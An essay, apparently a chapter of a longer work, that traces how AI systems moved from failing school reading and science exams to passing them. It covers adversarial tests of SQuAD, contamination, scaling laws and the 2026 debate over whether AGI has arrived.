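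According to *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension* (Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues, 2020), people who read a story mainly keep track of where everything is, what happens in what order, what causes what, and why the characters act as they do. This research on human readers suggests that good answers to questions about a story depend on the same information.

The examiner has little interest in the particular passage. The answers are a sample, from which the examiner infers how well the child would read something else. Test designers often make this inference with the Rasch model, which gives each person an ability *a* and each question a difficulty *d*:

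probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − d))

The average child has an ability of 0. If a share *p* of children get a question right, its difficulty is roughly the natural logarithm of (1 − p) ÷ p. A question that 80 percent answer correctly therefore has a difficulty of about −1.39. The formula gives the average child an 80 percent chance of getting it right, and a child at the 84th percentile, with an ability of 1, about a 92 percent chance.

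The model describes each reader with a single number. This is a reasonable simplification for children because they have grown up in the same physical world and read in broadly similar ways. A child who can explain why a character hid a letter can almost certainly also say which room the character was in. The scale was not designed for a program that might be able to do only one of these.

### Science exams, 2016 to 2019

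In early 2016 Aristo scored 75 percent on New York's fourth-grade science questions, 63 percent on the eighth-grade questions and 41 percent on the twelfth-grade questions. Guessing would give about 25 percent. The tests included only multiple-choice questions without diagrams, and Clark and Etzioni wrote that no system came close to passing a complete fourth-grade exam.

The institute also ran a contest open to outsiders from October 2015 to February 2016. It drew 780 teams, of which 170 submitted a final program. Each team received 2,500 eighth-grade questions with answers for training. To prevent people from answering by hand, the organisers hid the 2,583 genuine test questions among more than 18,000 artificial ones.

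Schoenick and colleagues report that a simple search of Wikipedia got 40.7 percent of the test questions right. The winner, Chaim Linhart, scored 59.31 percent, and the next two teams finished within about a point of him. All three relied mostly on search. Linhart estimated that search alone could have scored 55 percent, with much of the rest coming from features such as the length of the answers or the presence of an option like "none of the above". These features are shortcuts because they reflect how people write exams and require no knowledge of science.

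The winners failed on questions that called for a chain of reasoning. One was about how a star's distance from Earth relates to its other properties. The right answer is that a nearer star looks brighter, and the wrong answers combine nearly the same words differently. All three winners thought that scoring 80 percent or more would require deeper reasoning about meaning.

Aristo passed that mark in 2019. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* reports 91.6 percent on the eighth-grade questions, or 109 out of 119, and more than 83 percent on the twelfth-grade ones. Aristo combined eight question-answering programs, some of which searched text while others reasoned over stored facts. Most of the gain came from two built on BERT and RoBERTa, language models already trained on a large amount of general text. The team trained them further on reading exams and science questions, and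 supplied each question with relevant sentences found by a search.

Three checks supported the result:

- **Newer exams.** The team ran Aristo on eighth-grade exams from 2017 to 2019, which were not in its datasets. It averaged 93.3 percent, so it had not merely adapted to the older ones.
- **Answers without questions.** A model that saw only the answer options got 38 percent. Wording gave away something, but not much.
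- **Extra wrong answers.** The team added four wrong options to each question, chosen to fool Aristo, and retrained it. Scores fell by about 10 percent.

Aristo's passing score covers only the multiple-choice questions without diagrams, which make up about a quarter of the eighth-grade exam. Aristo did not attempt the rest. The team did not claim that it answered as a person would. When they examined 30 of its mistakes, the most common cause, at 57 percent, was that the search had found nothing to support the right answer. Aristo had found good evidence and still chosen wrongly in only four cases.

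Etzioni was one of the authors, but the pass evidently did little to shorten his forecast. Five months later, he still estimated that machines were decades behind a five-year-old.

### SQuAD and the added sentences

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) is a reading test with 107,785 questions that people wrote about paragraphs from Wikipedia. Every answer is a phrase in the paragraph, so the program only has to find it. The usual score, F1, gives partial credit for words that an answer shares with the correct one. In January 2018 systems from Microsoft and Alibaba narrowly beat the human score on a stricter measure that counts only exact matches, though people stayed ahead on F1.

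There was already good reason to doubt that this meant human-level reading. Six months earlier, Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, had added one irrelevant sentence to the end of each paragraph. They produced the sentences in four steps:

1. A program replaced key words in the question with similar or opposite ones, so that "ABC" became "NBC" and "domestic" became "foreign".
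2. It picked a false answer of the same type as the true one.
3. It combined the two into a statement.
4. People corrected the grammar and threw out any sentence that contradicted the right answer.

In one example, a leading system read a paragraph about how John Elway led the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. Asked which quarterback was 38 in that game, it correctly answered Elway. Jia and Liang then added a sentence to the paragraph about a quarterback called Jeff Dean who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and the system changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

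Across 16 published systems, the average F1 score fell from 75 to 36. Jia and Liang also tried ten-word strings that did not form sentences on four of the systems, and their average dropped to about 7. The systems had learned to look for a passage that resembled the question, which usually works in Wikipedia because a paragraph rarely contains two such passages.

People did much better, but a fair comparison has to account for how the test was scored. The drop to 36 comes from trying up to five added sentences and keeping the most harmful one. Under that rule human scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, partly because anyone who answers five times has five chances to make a mistake. When Jia and Liang instead added one sentence at random, people lost only 3.4 points, while the 16 systems still lost nearly 29 on average.

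### XLNet and the old man's directions

Dunietz and colleagues worked at Elemental Cognition, a company founded by David Ferrucci, who had led the development of IBM's quiz-playing program Watson. They thought most reading tests, even those with hard questions, tested understanding haphazardly. They proposed listing what a reader must understand about the space, time, causes and motives in a story, and then asking about all of it.

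The researchers tested XLNet, a language model comparable to the best of its day. They had trained it further on RACE, a collection of English exams for Chinese school pupils, where it scored 81.75 percent. For the new test, they wrote 201 multiple-choice questions about two stories from the same collection.

In one of the stories, Mr. Green is driving at night and asks an old man at the roadside how to get to the Sun Hotel. The old man offers to show him and gets into the car. Twelve miles later they reach the old man's house, where he finally explains that the hotel is nine miles back. One of the original exam questions is where Mr. Green wanted to sleep, which a reader can answer from the first few lines.

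One of the new questions was "How did the man's directions actually turn out?" The four options differ only in whether the old man or Mr. Green gave the directions, and in which of the two wanted to go where the directions led. The correct answer is that the old man's directions led to where the old man wanted to go, which is the point of the story, though the story never states it.

Every question also had at least one partner that tested the same fact in other words. The partner to this one was about what happened when the two men drove together, and the answer was that they came to a small house. Dunietz and colleagues counted the results both ways:

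| | XLNet | People | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each question counted separately | 37% | 96% | 15% |
| All wordings must be right | 20% | 93% | 4% |

XLNet answered both wordings of a question correctly 20 percent of the time. That is closer to the 14 percent expected if its answers to the two wordings were unrelated (0.37 × 0.37) than to the roughly 37 percent expected if rewording made little difference.

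Elemental Cognition gave the result on its website as "more like 20%", which is the stricter count. The website also says the questions were about a kindergarten story, whereas the published paper used the two exam stories. The difference matters little to the conclusion, but the figure comparable to the 82 percent on RACE is 37 percent, because the 20 percent was counted differently.

The study was small. The human scores came from two well-educated colleagues, and one annotator drafted the questions. The team also wrote wrong answers meant to mislead programs, for instance by reusing words from the story, but these rarely misled people. The gap between people and programs was far too big for these details to explain.

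Elemental Cognition argued that people understand stories through "mental models" of the world, while systems such as XLNet and GPT-2 learn only how words go together. It said it was "not clear how the standard approach can ever recover" such models. Its example was a first-grade story about a mint plant that turns brown in a bedroom and is then moved to a sunny window by its owner. People asked to complete the last sentence all wrote that the plant recovered. GPT-2 did so in only a few of 15 attempts.

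### How current models do

The standard approach, with much larger models and more text, has since produced systems that pass. Srivatsa and colleagues gave 11 language models 240 multiple-choice reading questions from NAEP and used the Rasch model to place them among American pupils. These are the estimated percentiles for five of the models, where 50 is the average pupil in that grade:

| Model | Grade 4 | Grade 8 | Grade 12 |
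|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (OpenAI, 2025) | 99.3 | 99.1 | 86.7 |
| LLaMA 3.1, 70B (Meta, 2024) | 99.9 | 96.7 | 83.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (OpenAI, 2023) | 99.7 | 98.2 | 68.3 |
| LLaMA 2, 13B (Meta, 2023) | 99.7 | 94.9 | 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math (Alibaba, 2024) | 72.0 | 36.5 | 43.4 |

All 11 models beat the average fourth-grader, including those released in 2023 and Qwen2.5-Math, which its makers had specialised for mathematics. A third-grade reading exam, for children a year younger, no longer separates machines from people. Small differences near the top mean little, because a single question can move a model by several places.

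Results are similar on exams for older students. *Alvorada-Bench* (2025) compared 20 models with the more than four million Brazilians who took the national university entrance exam in 2024. Every model beat the students' average in humanities, natural sciences and languages. OpenAI's o3 got every language question right and at least 94 percent in each of the other areas. *Assessment of Evolving Large Language Models in Upper Secondary Mathematics* (Setälä, Sikström and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the mathematics paper of Finland's school-leaving exam. The first models tested got middling grades, while some later ones got perfect or nearly perfect scores.

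Questions with pictures were harder, at least for the models of 2024. The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) tests how well 15-year-olds can apply what they have learned. *PISA-Bench* (Haller, Barth and colleagues, 2025) contains 122 old PISA questions that depend on an image, such as counting dice in a drawing as seen from above. GPT-4o, the best model tested, got 71 percent in English. On questions about space and geometry, error rates ranged from 50 to 79 percent. Most of the models tested were small, and all are now well behind the best.

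Newer models still have weaknesses on school material. In *LiveK12Bench* (2026), a test based on high-school exams, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored highest in most subjects, at around 90 percent, but its scores fell by 28 to 39 points on sets of especially hard questions. Students also normally do worse on hard questions than on easy ones.

Teenagers' reading scores have fallen, but by far too little to account for the change in how machines compare with them. The Indian Express' *Math and reading scores fall to record lows* reports that the average reading score in wealthy countries fell by 28 points between the 2015 and 2025 rounds of PISA, to 461. That decline amounts to about a year and a half of schooling.

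Models have also improved on questions about motive, which XLNet handled poorly. *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 scored 89 percent on a story comprehension test in German. In an earlier study by the same group, adults had averaged 64 percent and adolescents 50 percent. GPT-3.5 scored 56 percent in both German and English, but in English the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was not statistically significant.

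### Full marks for reading, 57 percent overall

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its 33 authors include Marcus, a persistent sceptic.

They took ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists have built up from a century of human test results. Each ability counts for 10 percent, and a system that passes everything scores 100. These were their results for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

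| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving what is stored | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing. GPT-4 had lost points because it struggled with the letters inside words, long documents and careful proofreading. GPT-5's total score of 57 reflects OpenAI's models as of mid-2025, and the company has since released stronger ones.

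Equal weighting is a choice, and different weights would give different totals. The most informative score is GPT-5's zero for storing long-term memories. The tasks include recalling what a user discussed yesterday or the main conflict in a film shown last weekend. Almost any third-grader can do this and GPT-5 couldn't, but no reading exam would reveal that failure, because the passage stays in front of the candidate throughout.

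### What a pass proves

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has argued that a test valid for children may not be valid for machines. A test is valid if its score supports the conclusion people want to draw from it. When a child passes a reading exam, the school concludes that she can follow written instructions, learn from a textbook and remember some of it a week later. The exam checks none of this directly. The conclusion is safe because these abilities develop together in children, but GPT-5's row of scores is evidence that they don't have to develop together in machines.

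Dunietz and colleagues made a similar point about multiple-choice tests. When people take a test, examiners know roughly what they must do to succeed, but "an NLP system offers no such assurances" (NLP, or natural language processing, is the branch of AI that deals with text). The questions that are hard for a machine may also differ from those that are hard for a person. Exam designers value questions that separate strong readers from weak ones. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) tested models up to GPT-5.5 and found them poor at judging which questions do this. A model can evidently answer a reading exam without being a good judge of what makes it hard for a child.

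Contamination is a more specific problem. It means that test questions, or near copies, were in the system's training data. Suppose a model has memorised a share *c* of a test and would get a share *p* of unfamiliar questions right. Its score will be

c + (1 − c) × p

A model that would score 70 percent on new questions scores 82 percent if it has memorised the answers to 40 percent of the test. Developers train modern language models on much of the public internet, where researchers also find exam questions. The NAEP questions were public. Haller and colleagues used PISA questions from 2012 and earlier, and *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) took its 32 PISA reading questions from the 2009 survey.

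Contamination probably inflates some of these scores, but it is unlikely to explain the whole change. Raising a model's score from 60 percent to 92 through contamination alone would require leaking four-fifths of the test. Aristo did as well on exams from 2017 to 2019 as on older ones, though this doesn't entirely rule out leaks into the web text used to train its language models. Most importantly, people now give models unfamiliar documents every day and ask questions about them, and a system that had only memorised exams would be useless for this.

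The third difficulty is sensitivity to wording, which caused XLNet to fail. A person who understands a story can answer questions about it however they are worded. Later models are less sensitive, but the problem remains. Haller and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL, a large Chinese model, scored 69 percent on their PISA questions in English and 58 percent on the same questions in German, though translation errors may account for part of this. In the study of NAEP questions, a small model fell from the 98th percentile in fourth-grade reading to the 5th when the researchers told it to answer as an average fourth-grader would. The result was a badly exaggerated imitation of a child, but the model's "reading level" still depended on the instruction in a way that a child's does not.

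### When is it fair to raise the bar?

Many people in AI complain that critics change the standard whenever a machine meets it. Hendrycks and colleagues call AGI a "constantly moving goalpost" and say that the shifting criteria have led to unproductive debates. The record of school tests partly supports this complaint. Etzioni used to say that no program could read a chapter and answer questions about it as a 10-year-old can. Programs now do this, and critics who thought the test was important can't dismiss the result.

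But critics sometimes have good reason to ask for more, and the best reason is evidence that a system's score came from something other than the ability being tested. Jia and Liang found such evidence when they changed SQuAD in a way that barely affected people and the systems' scores collapsed. After that, it was reasonable to want a harder test, whatever the systems scored on the original. By the same standard, if a system keeps its score when someone rewords the questions, adds distracting sentences and uses new passages, critics can no longer fairly call the result a trick.

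Critics can also fairly hold a machine to a higher standard if they asked for it before the machine passed, because they have not changed their standard in response. Davis objected to science exams in 2014, five years before Aristo's success, and Clark and Etzioni themselves wrote that a pass would not settle the matter. Davis's later list of results that would impress him weakens this defense, because it included a program that could read a simple story and answer questions about it.

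Raising the standard for general intelligence is unfair when the only thing that has changed is that a machine has met it. One sign of this is a replacement test that most people would fail. A third-grader can have general intelligence without being able to do research mathematics, so a machine's failure at research mathematics wouldn't show that it lacked general intelligence. Another sign is a standard so vague that no result could meet it. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid both problems by testing what educated adults can commonly do and by publishing the tasks and their weights. If a model scores 100 percent and someone wants to add an eleventh ability to the original ten, everyone can see the change and ask for the reason.

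## Did the systems that followed stay narrow?

The models that now pass school reading exams are not narrow. The same network can also translate, write software and answer questions about law. A user can give it a new task by typing a request, without rebuilding or retraining it, though it may do the task badly.

The main counterargument to Etzioni and other sceptics is that later, more general systems took many of their methods from narrow ones. AlphaGo could only play Go, but many of the methods inside narrow systems were more general than the systems themselves. Backpropagation, which trained the 2012 image classifier, also trains language models. In 2015 Kaiming He and three colleagues at Microsoft won the ImageNet competition with a new type of layer, which later made AlphaGo Zero much stronger and is now used in nearly all language models. The transformer, the network design behind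 these models, began in 2017 as a better way to translate English into German and French. Ilya Sutskever co-wrote the papers on the 2012 classifier, AlphaGo and GPT-3, the first language model to handle a very wide range of tasks.

This line of descent is much easier to see in hindsight. An observer in 2016 would have had to guess which parts of the narrow systems would be useful elsewhere. AlphaGo's tree search, for example, played no part in GPT-3.

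### Learning by predicting text

Pretraining means training a model to predict the next piece of text in a very large and mostly unlabelled collection. The cycle is nearly the same as for the image classifier:

1. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are short words or parts of words. GPT-3 had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.
2. The network takes in a stretch of text and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.
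3. The program looks up the token that actually came next and computes the error as before. If the text is "The capital of Australia is", the error is large when the network gave "Canberra" a low probability.
4. Backpropagation guides a small adjustment to every connection, as it does for pictures.

The important difference from ImageNet is that nobody has to label anything in the third step, because the next word serves as the label. The collection can therefore grow to include much of the public web. To generate new text, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

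A network can predict many words from simple patterns in language, such as "the" often following "of". Once it has learned these, most of the remaining error comes from words that depend on something harder. The number after "348 + 271 =" depends on arithmetic, and the German half of a bilingual leaflet depends on the English half. The next move in the record of a chess game has to be legal, and a character's reply in a story depends on what she knows. Training on this one task therefore rewards many skills, to the extent that the text contains them.

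It also rewards memorising and shortcuts whenever these lower the error more easily. Only experiments can show which of these a network has learned.

### GPT-3 and examples in the prompt

Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI ran such experiments on GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). GPT-3 had 175 billion adjustable numbers, mostly connection strengths, and had trained on about 300 billion tokens, largely from web pages. They tested whether the model could do a task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, the text a user gives a model to continue.

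If a prompt contains the pairs "hot, cold" and "tall, short" and then the word "early", a good prediction for the next word is "late". The network's connections don't change when it processes a prompt, so the same network can supply opposites for one user and French translations for another. Pretraining encourages this ability because web pages are full of lists, tables and exercises whose first entries show the pattern for the later ones.

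With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers correctly every time, three-digit numbers about 80 percent of the time and five-digit numbers 9 percent of the time. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so GPT-3 had not simply memorised the sums. It also answered 71 percent of the questions in a trivia test correctly, slightly more than a specially trained system that could look up documents.

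However, GPT-3 often did worse than specialised systems. On the harder part of RACE, the collection of Chinese school exams, it scored 47 percent, while XLNet had scored 82 percent on the whole collection after training for it. Brown and colleagues also could not tell how much GPT-3 was learning a task from the examples and how much it was recognising one from its pretraining. The difference matters under Chollet's definition of intelligence, because only learning from the examples counts as acquiring a new skill.

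### What scaling laws state

OpenAI had a reason to expect that a bigger model would do better. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (January 2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues trained many models of different sizes and found that the average prediction error fell along a smooth curve. With enough data and training,

error ≈ (constant ÷ N)^0.076

where N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model. Making a model ten times as large multiplies the error by about 0.84. Kaplan and colleagues found similar curves for the amount of text and the amount of computing, and some held over more than a ten-million-fold range.

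Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the recipe in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Their formula combines size with D, the number of tokens in the training text:

error ≈ 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28

The first term is the error that would remain however large the model and its training text, since no model can predict text perfectly. The other two are the penalties for a model that is too small and for too little text. The formula gives these values for two DeepMind models that used roughly equal amounts of computing:

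| Model | N | D | Penalty for size | Penalty for text | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla did beat Gopher on most tests, despite being a quarter of the size.

These laws describe average error and don't predict when a particular skill will appear. A 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 got two-digit sums right only about half the time, and nothing in the error curve indicated that they would become easy at 175 billion. The laws are also patterns in measurements, and they may not continue. Still, forecasters in 2020 could use them to estimate how much the next increase in resources would reduce average error, which they could not do from a victory at Go.

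### The range in late 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had produced with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it by imagining that each whole number x is prime with probability 1 ÷ ln(x), independently of the others. Up to a million, this gives about 78,627 primes, and the true count is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the gap between the two counts never grows much faster than the square root of the limit, which is 1,000 for a limit of a million.

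The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. The organisations behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified it a day later. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the organisations ran several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect argument.

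In October a Claude model had settled a well-known question in computer science. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and researchers had come to assume that no method could be substantially faster. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, give a method that takes about n^1.9992 steps. For a billion numbers this saves less than 2 percent of the time, even if each step is as fast as in the textbook method, so the result's importance is theoretical.

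Claude found the algorithm by modifying a 1982 method for multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers, so that it skips work on entries of the answer that aren't needed. Researchers had already shown that 3SUM and many other problems could be converted into the problem of computing only the needed entries, originally to argue that this problem must be hard. The same conversions now give faster ways to solve those other problems, including finding the shortest routes between all points in a network. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had earlier tried similar approaches with different algebraic identities and failed. They simplified and extended Claude's result.

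The range extends beyond mathematics to programming and forecasting. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved a program of about 535,000 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days. The forecasting platform Metaculus compared ten professionals with the ten best AI forecasters on questions from May to August 2026. Ben Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie.

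### The exchange in *Nature*

In February 2026, months before most of these results, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in a comment in *Nature* that AGI had already arrived. They started from a common definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and required breadth across fields and real competence in each.

According to Johnson, who described the comment for the University of California, Chen and colleagues sorted the evidence into three levels. The first is ordinary conversation and literacy. In a 2025 experiment at their university, judges thought GPT-4.5 was human 73 percent of the time, more often than they thought the actual humans were. The second is expert performance, such as winning gold medals at academic olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several subjects. The third is revolutionary discovery, which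 few people achieve. Chen and colleagues placed the best models at the second level and argued that this was enough to count as general intelligence, since people credit one another with it on much weaker evidence.

The results of that autumn strengthen their case for depth, at least in mathematics. The weak point in their case is "almost all", because GPT-5 scored zero on storing long-term memories. When the philosophy site Daily Nous reported on the comment in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, one reader replied that people with severe memory disorders are still generally intelligent. Both sides can accept the zero and still disagree about whether it rules out general intelligence, so this part of the dispute is about the definition.

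The same is true of learning speed. Critics object that models need far more data than children do. Chen and colleagues answered that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took one year. Chollet would agree that the two play equally well but would call the faster learner more intelligent.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised a deeper objection on Daily Nous. A large enough table of stored answers could pass any typed test, but the only intelligence involved would be that of its makers. How a system produces an answer is therefore evidence about its intelligence, and fairness to machines does not require ignoring it. This is close to Chollet's point about chess programs. But whether a given model works like a table of stored answers is a factual question. The recent proofs are relevant to it because the training data could not have contained a proof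 of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had one.

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Marcus replied to Chen and colleagues in *Nature* and at greater length online. They argued that AGI had originally meant flexible and reliable competence in unfamiliar situations, and that Chen and colleagues had replaced this with success on benchmarks. Capraro's summary of the reply appeared on 18 February in New Savanna's *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026).

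They also argued that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including new ones, but nobody concluded that pigeons reason flexibly. In a more recent comparison, language models often gave news outlets the same reliability ratings as human judges did. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, the people tended to withhold judgment, while the models still gave confident ratings. Anyone can test whether a model does this, and a better model might not do it.

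Some of the reply's other evidence is weaker. It cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years, but that forecast depends on how widely firms adopt AI as well as on what AI can do.

Part of the reply is also out of date. Marcus and his co-authors played down the models' mathematical results at the time, noting that some of the problems solved were obscure rather than deep and that the models mainly recombined known techniques. Obscurity cannot explain the results on 3SUM or the Riemann hypothesis. Recombination describes the 3SUM algorithm fairly well, but the work was not easy, since two leading experts had tried something similar and failed.

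It is too early to tell how original the Riemann proof is. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) that an earlier AI result on a weaker version of the hypothesis had used many familiar ideas, but that the new proof looked completely different at first glance. Aaronson thinks mathematicians will need years to extract its ideas.

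### Marcus on the Riemann proof

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant AGI had arrived. He wrote that Alpöge had guided the work for months and that an AGI would not have needed that guidance. Claude had also relied on Lean and on Mathlib's two million lines of mathematics, and few other fields have comparable resources. Marcus compared the proof to the 1997 victory of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue over Garry Kasparov, which led to little else.

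Alpöge's contribution did matter, though he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Other results needed much less guidance. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI gave one model about 4,000 problems in the autumn, mostly with a single prompt each, and released 722 manuscripts, three of which it withdrew. The weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis was among the few problems that got more than one prompt, so human help may still matter most on the hardest questions. But needing a collaborator is poor evidence against general intelligence, since mathematicians often collaborate.

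The comparison with Deep Blue does not fit the system as a whole, because Deep Blue only played chess, while versions of Claude found the 3SUM algorithm and rewrote Sumner's program. The comparison may still fit the proof. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability behind the proof does not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, and that the same models would struggle to plan a wedding.

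Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades about the dangers of advanced AI, drew a much more alarming conclusion from similar premises. In a post quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he predicted that the methods would make AI very good at anything people can definitely test. Marcus also thinks that checkable answers were crucial, but the two disagree about how much of the world is checkable. Marcus contrasts mathematics with medicine, business and robotics, whereas Yudkowsky counts making AI better at building AI among the testable tasks.

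### Broad but shallow

When OpenAI's o3 was among the leading models, Marcus proposed the term "broad, shallow intelligence" for language models, rather than calling them narrow. He accepts that they can attempt a great many kinds of problem, but calls them shallow because they produce the right kind of language without a deep grasp of what it means, and so make things up and fail to check their work. His example is puzzles about ferrying people or animals across a river. A shallow system imitates the wording of similar puzzles instead of reasoning about boats and passengers, as a deep system would, so it goes wrong when someone changes the conditions.

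The label combines a claim about depth with a claim about reliability, and the evidence from 2026 affects them differently. In mathematics, at least, "shallow" no longer fits, because a system that only imitated the wording of earlier proofs could not have contributed much to 17 million lines that independent checkers accept.

Proofs that pass a proof checker don't show that the models are reliable, because the checker rejects mistakes before anyone relies on them. Aaronson notes that no AI result with a Lean certificate has needed a retraction so far, while several without one have. The models therefore still make serious errors in mathematics, and someone who asks for advice about a contract has no such checker to catch errors in the answer.

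Specific examples of shallowness have tended to go out of date. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), Marcus and Davis answered two Google researchers who had declared that AGI was already here. They listed things that the models of the day could not do, such as counting, multiplying five-digit numbers and reliably following the rules of chess. Two years later, Hendrycks and colleagues, including Marcus, gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics, though the general complaint about reliability remained.

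### Hassabis's demand for every human ability

Demis Hassabis of DeepMind uses a much stricter definition of AGI. In a January 2026 interview at Davos, transcribed in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026), he defined it as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans, "and I mean all". He included the greatest human achievements, so an AGI would have to be able to invent a theory like general relativity, or a new genre of art as Picasso did. He considered coming up with an important new conjecture much harder than solving one. He also wanted physical intelligence, the control of the body that athletes show.

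The Riemann proof does not meet this standard, since Riemann supplied the conjecture. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis has also proposed an "Einstein Test". A system would get only the physics known before one of Einstein's theories, and would pass if it arrived at the theory.

Chen and colleagues compare a machine with an individual person, while Hassabis compares it with what human brains have achieved across history. Someone could accept every result of 2026 and still choose either standard, so the two sides are not disagreeing about what the machines can do. Hassabis can't fairly be accused of raising his standard in response to the Riemann proof, because he set it ten months earlier. But no individual can do everything on his list, so a machine that fails his test might still be as generally intelligent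 as most people.

### Uneven ability and robots

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI to combine superhuman ability in some areas with subhuman ability in others, in patterns unlike any person's. They reject the view of intelligence as a single line with humans at one point on it, which causes much of the confusion. On their view, an AI that proves a famous hypothesis may still fail at some tasks that people find easier.

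In an April interview, Hassabis himself named several gaps: models do not keep learning from new experience, lose track of information over long tasks, and can make basic logical mistakes even though they solve hard mathematical problems (Tom's Guide, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, 2026). Researchers can measure whether each of these gaps persists.

Robotics is the most visible gap. Two days after the Riemann announcement, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that there was still no "level-5" self-driving car, one that can drive itself anywhere a person could. He wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, while car companies have billions of hours of data. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training.

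NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes readers who objected. One pointed out that a 17-year-old brings 17 years of experience to the first driving lesson, which is a fair correction to the figure of 20 hours. Another said that self-driving cars already carry paying passengers. They do, but only in particular areas, so this does not contradict LeCun's claim about level 5. None of the quoted replies named a robot that could match the eight-year-old.

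Pretraining helps explain the gap. People have written a great deal about mathematics but very little about how hard to grip a wet glass or how to shift their weight on a stair, so a model trained to predict text has much less material for learning these physical skills.

How much this counts against AGI again depends on the definition. Chen and colleagues leave out bodily skill, arguing that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not make him less intelligent. The philosopher Daniel Story objected on Daily Nous that they had defined AGI by the tasks humans can do, some of which involve moving. Marcus records that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, limits the test to cognitive problems that ordinary people can solve. Even by this standard, Legg did not think AGI had arrived at the time of o3. High-level machine intelligence, the survey standard, covers every job, including plumbing and nursing,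 so slow progress in robotics alone would delay it.

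## Do today's general models still depend on prepared data?

Pretraining freed developers from labelling every example, but a network that has only been pretrained just continues text. If someone asks it a question, it may well produce five more, because lists of questions are common on the web. To make it useful, developers train it further on material that people have chosen, written or built for the purpose. Sceptics therefore still point to prepared data, arguing that today's models look general because companies pay to teach them one kind of work after another.

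### What people supply now

Developers first filter the text, because much of the raw web is advertising, spam or copies of other pages. For *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), Guilherme Penedo and colleagues at the company Hugging Face wrote instructions for a language model to grade about 460,000 web pages for educational value. They then trained a small classifier to imitate the grades and used it to select 1.3 trillion tokens from a collection of 15 trillion. A network trained on the selected pages scored 37 percent on a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 33 percent for one trained on unselected pages.

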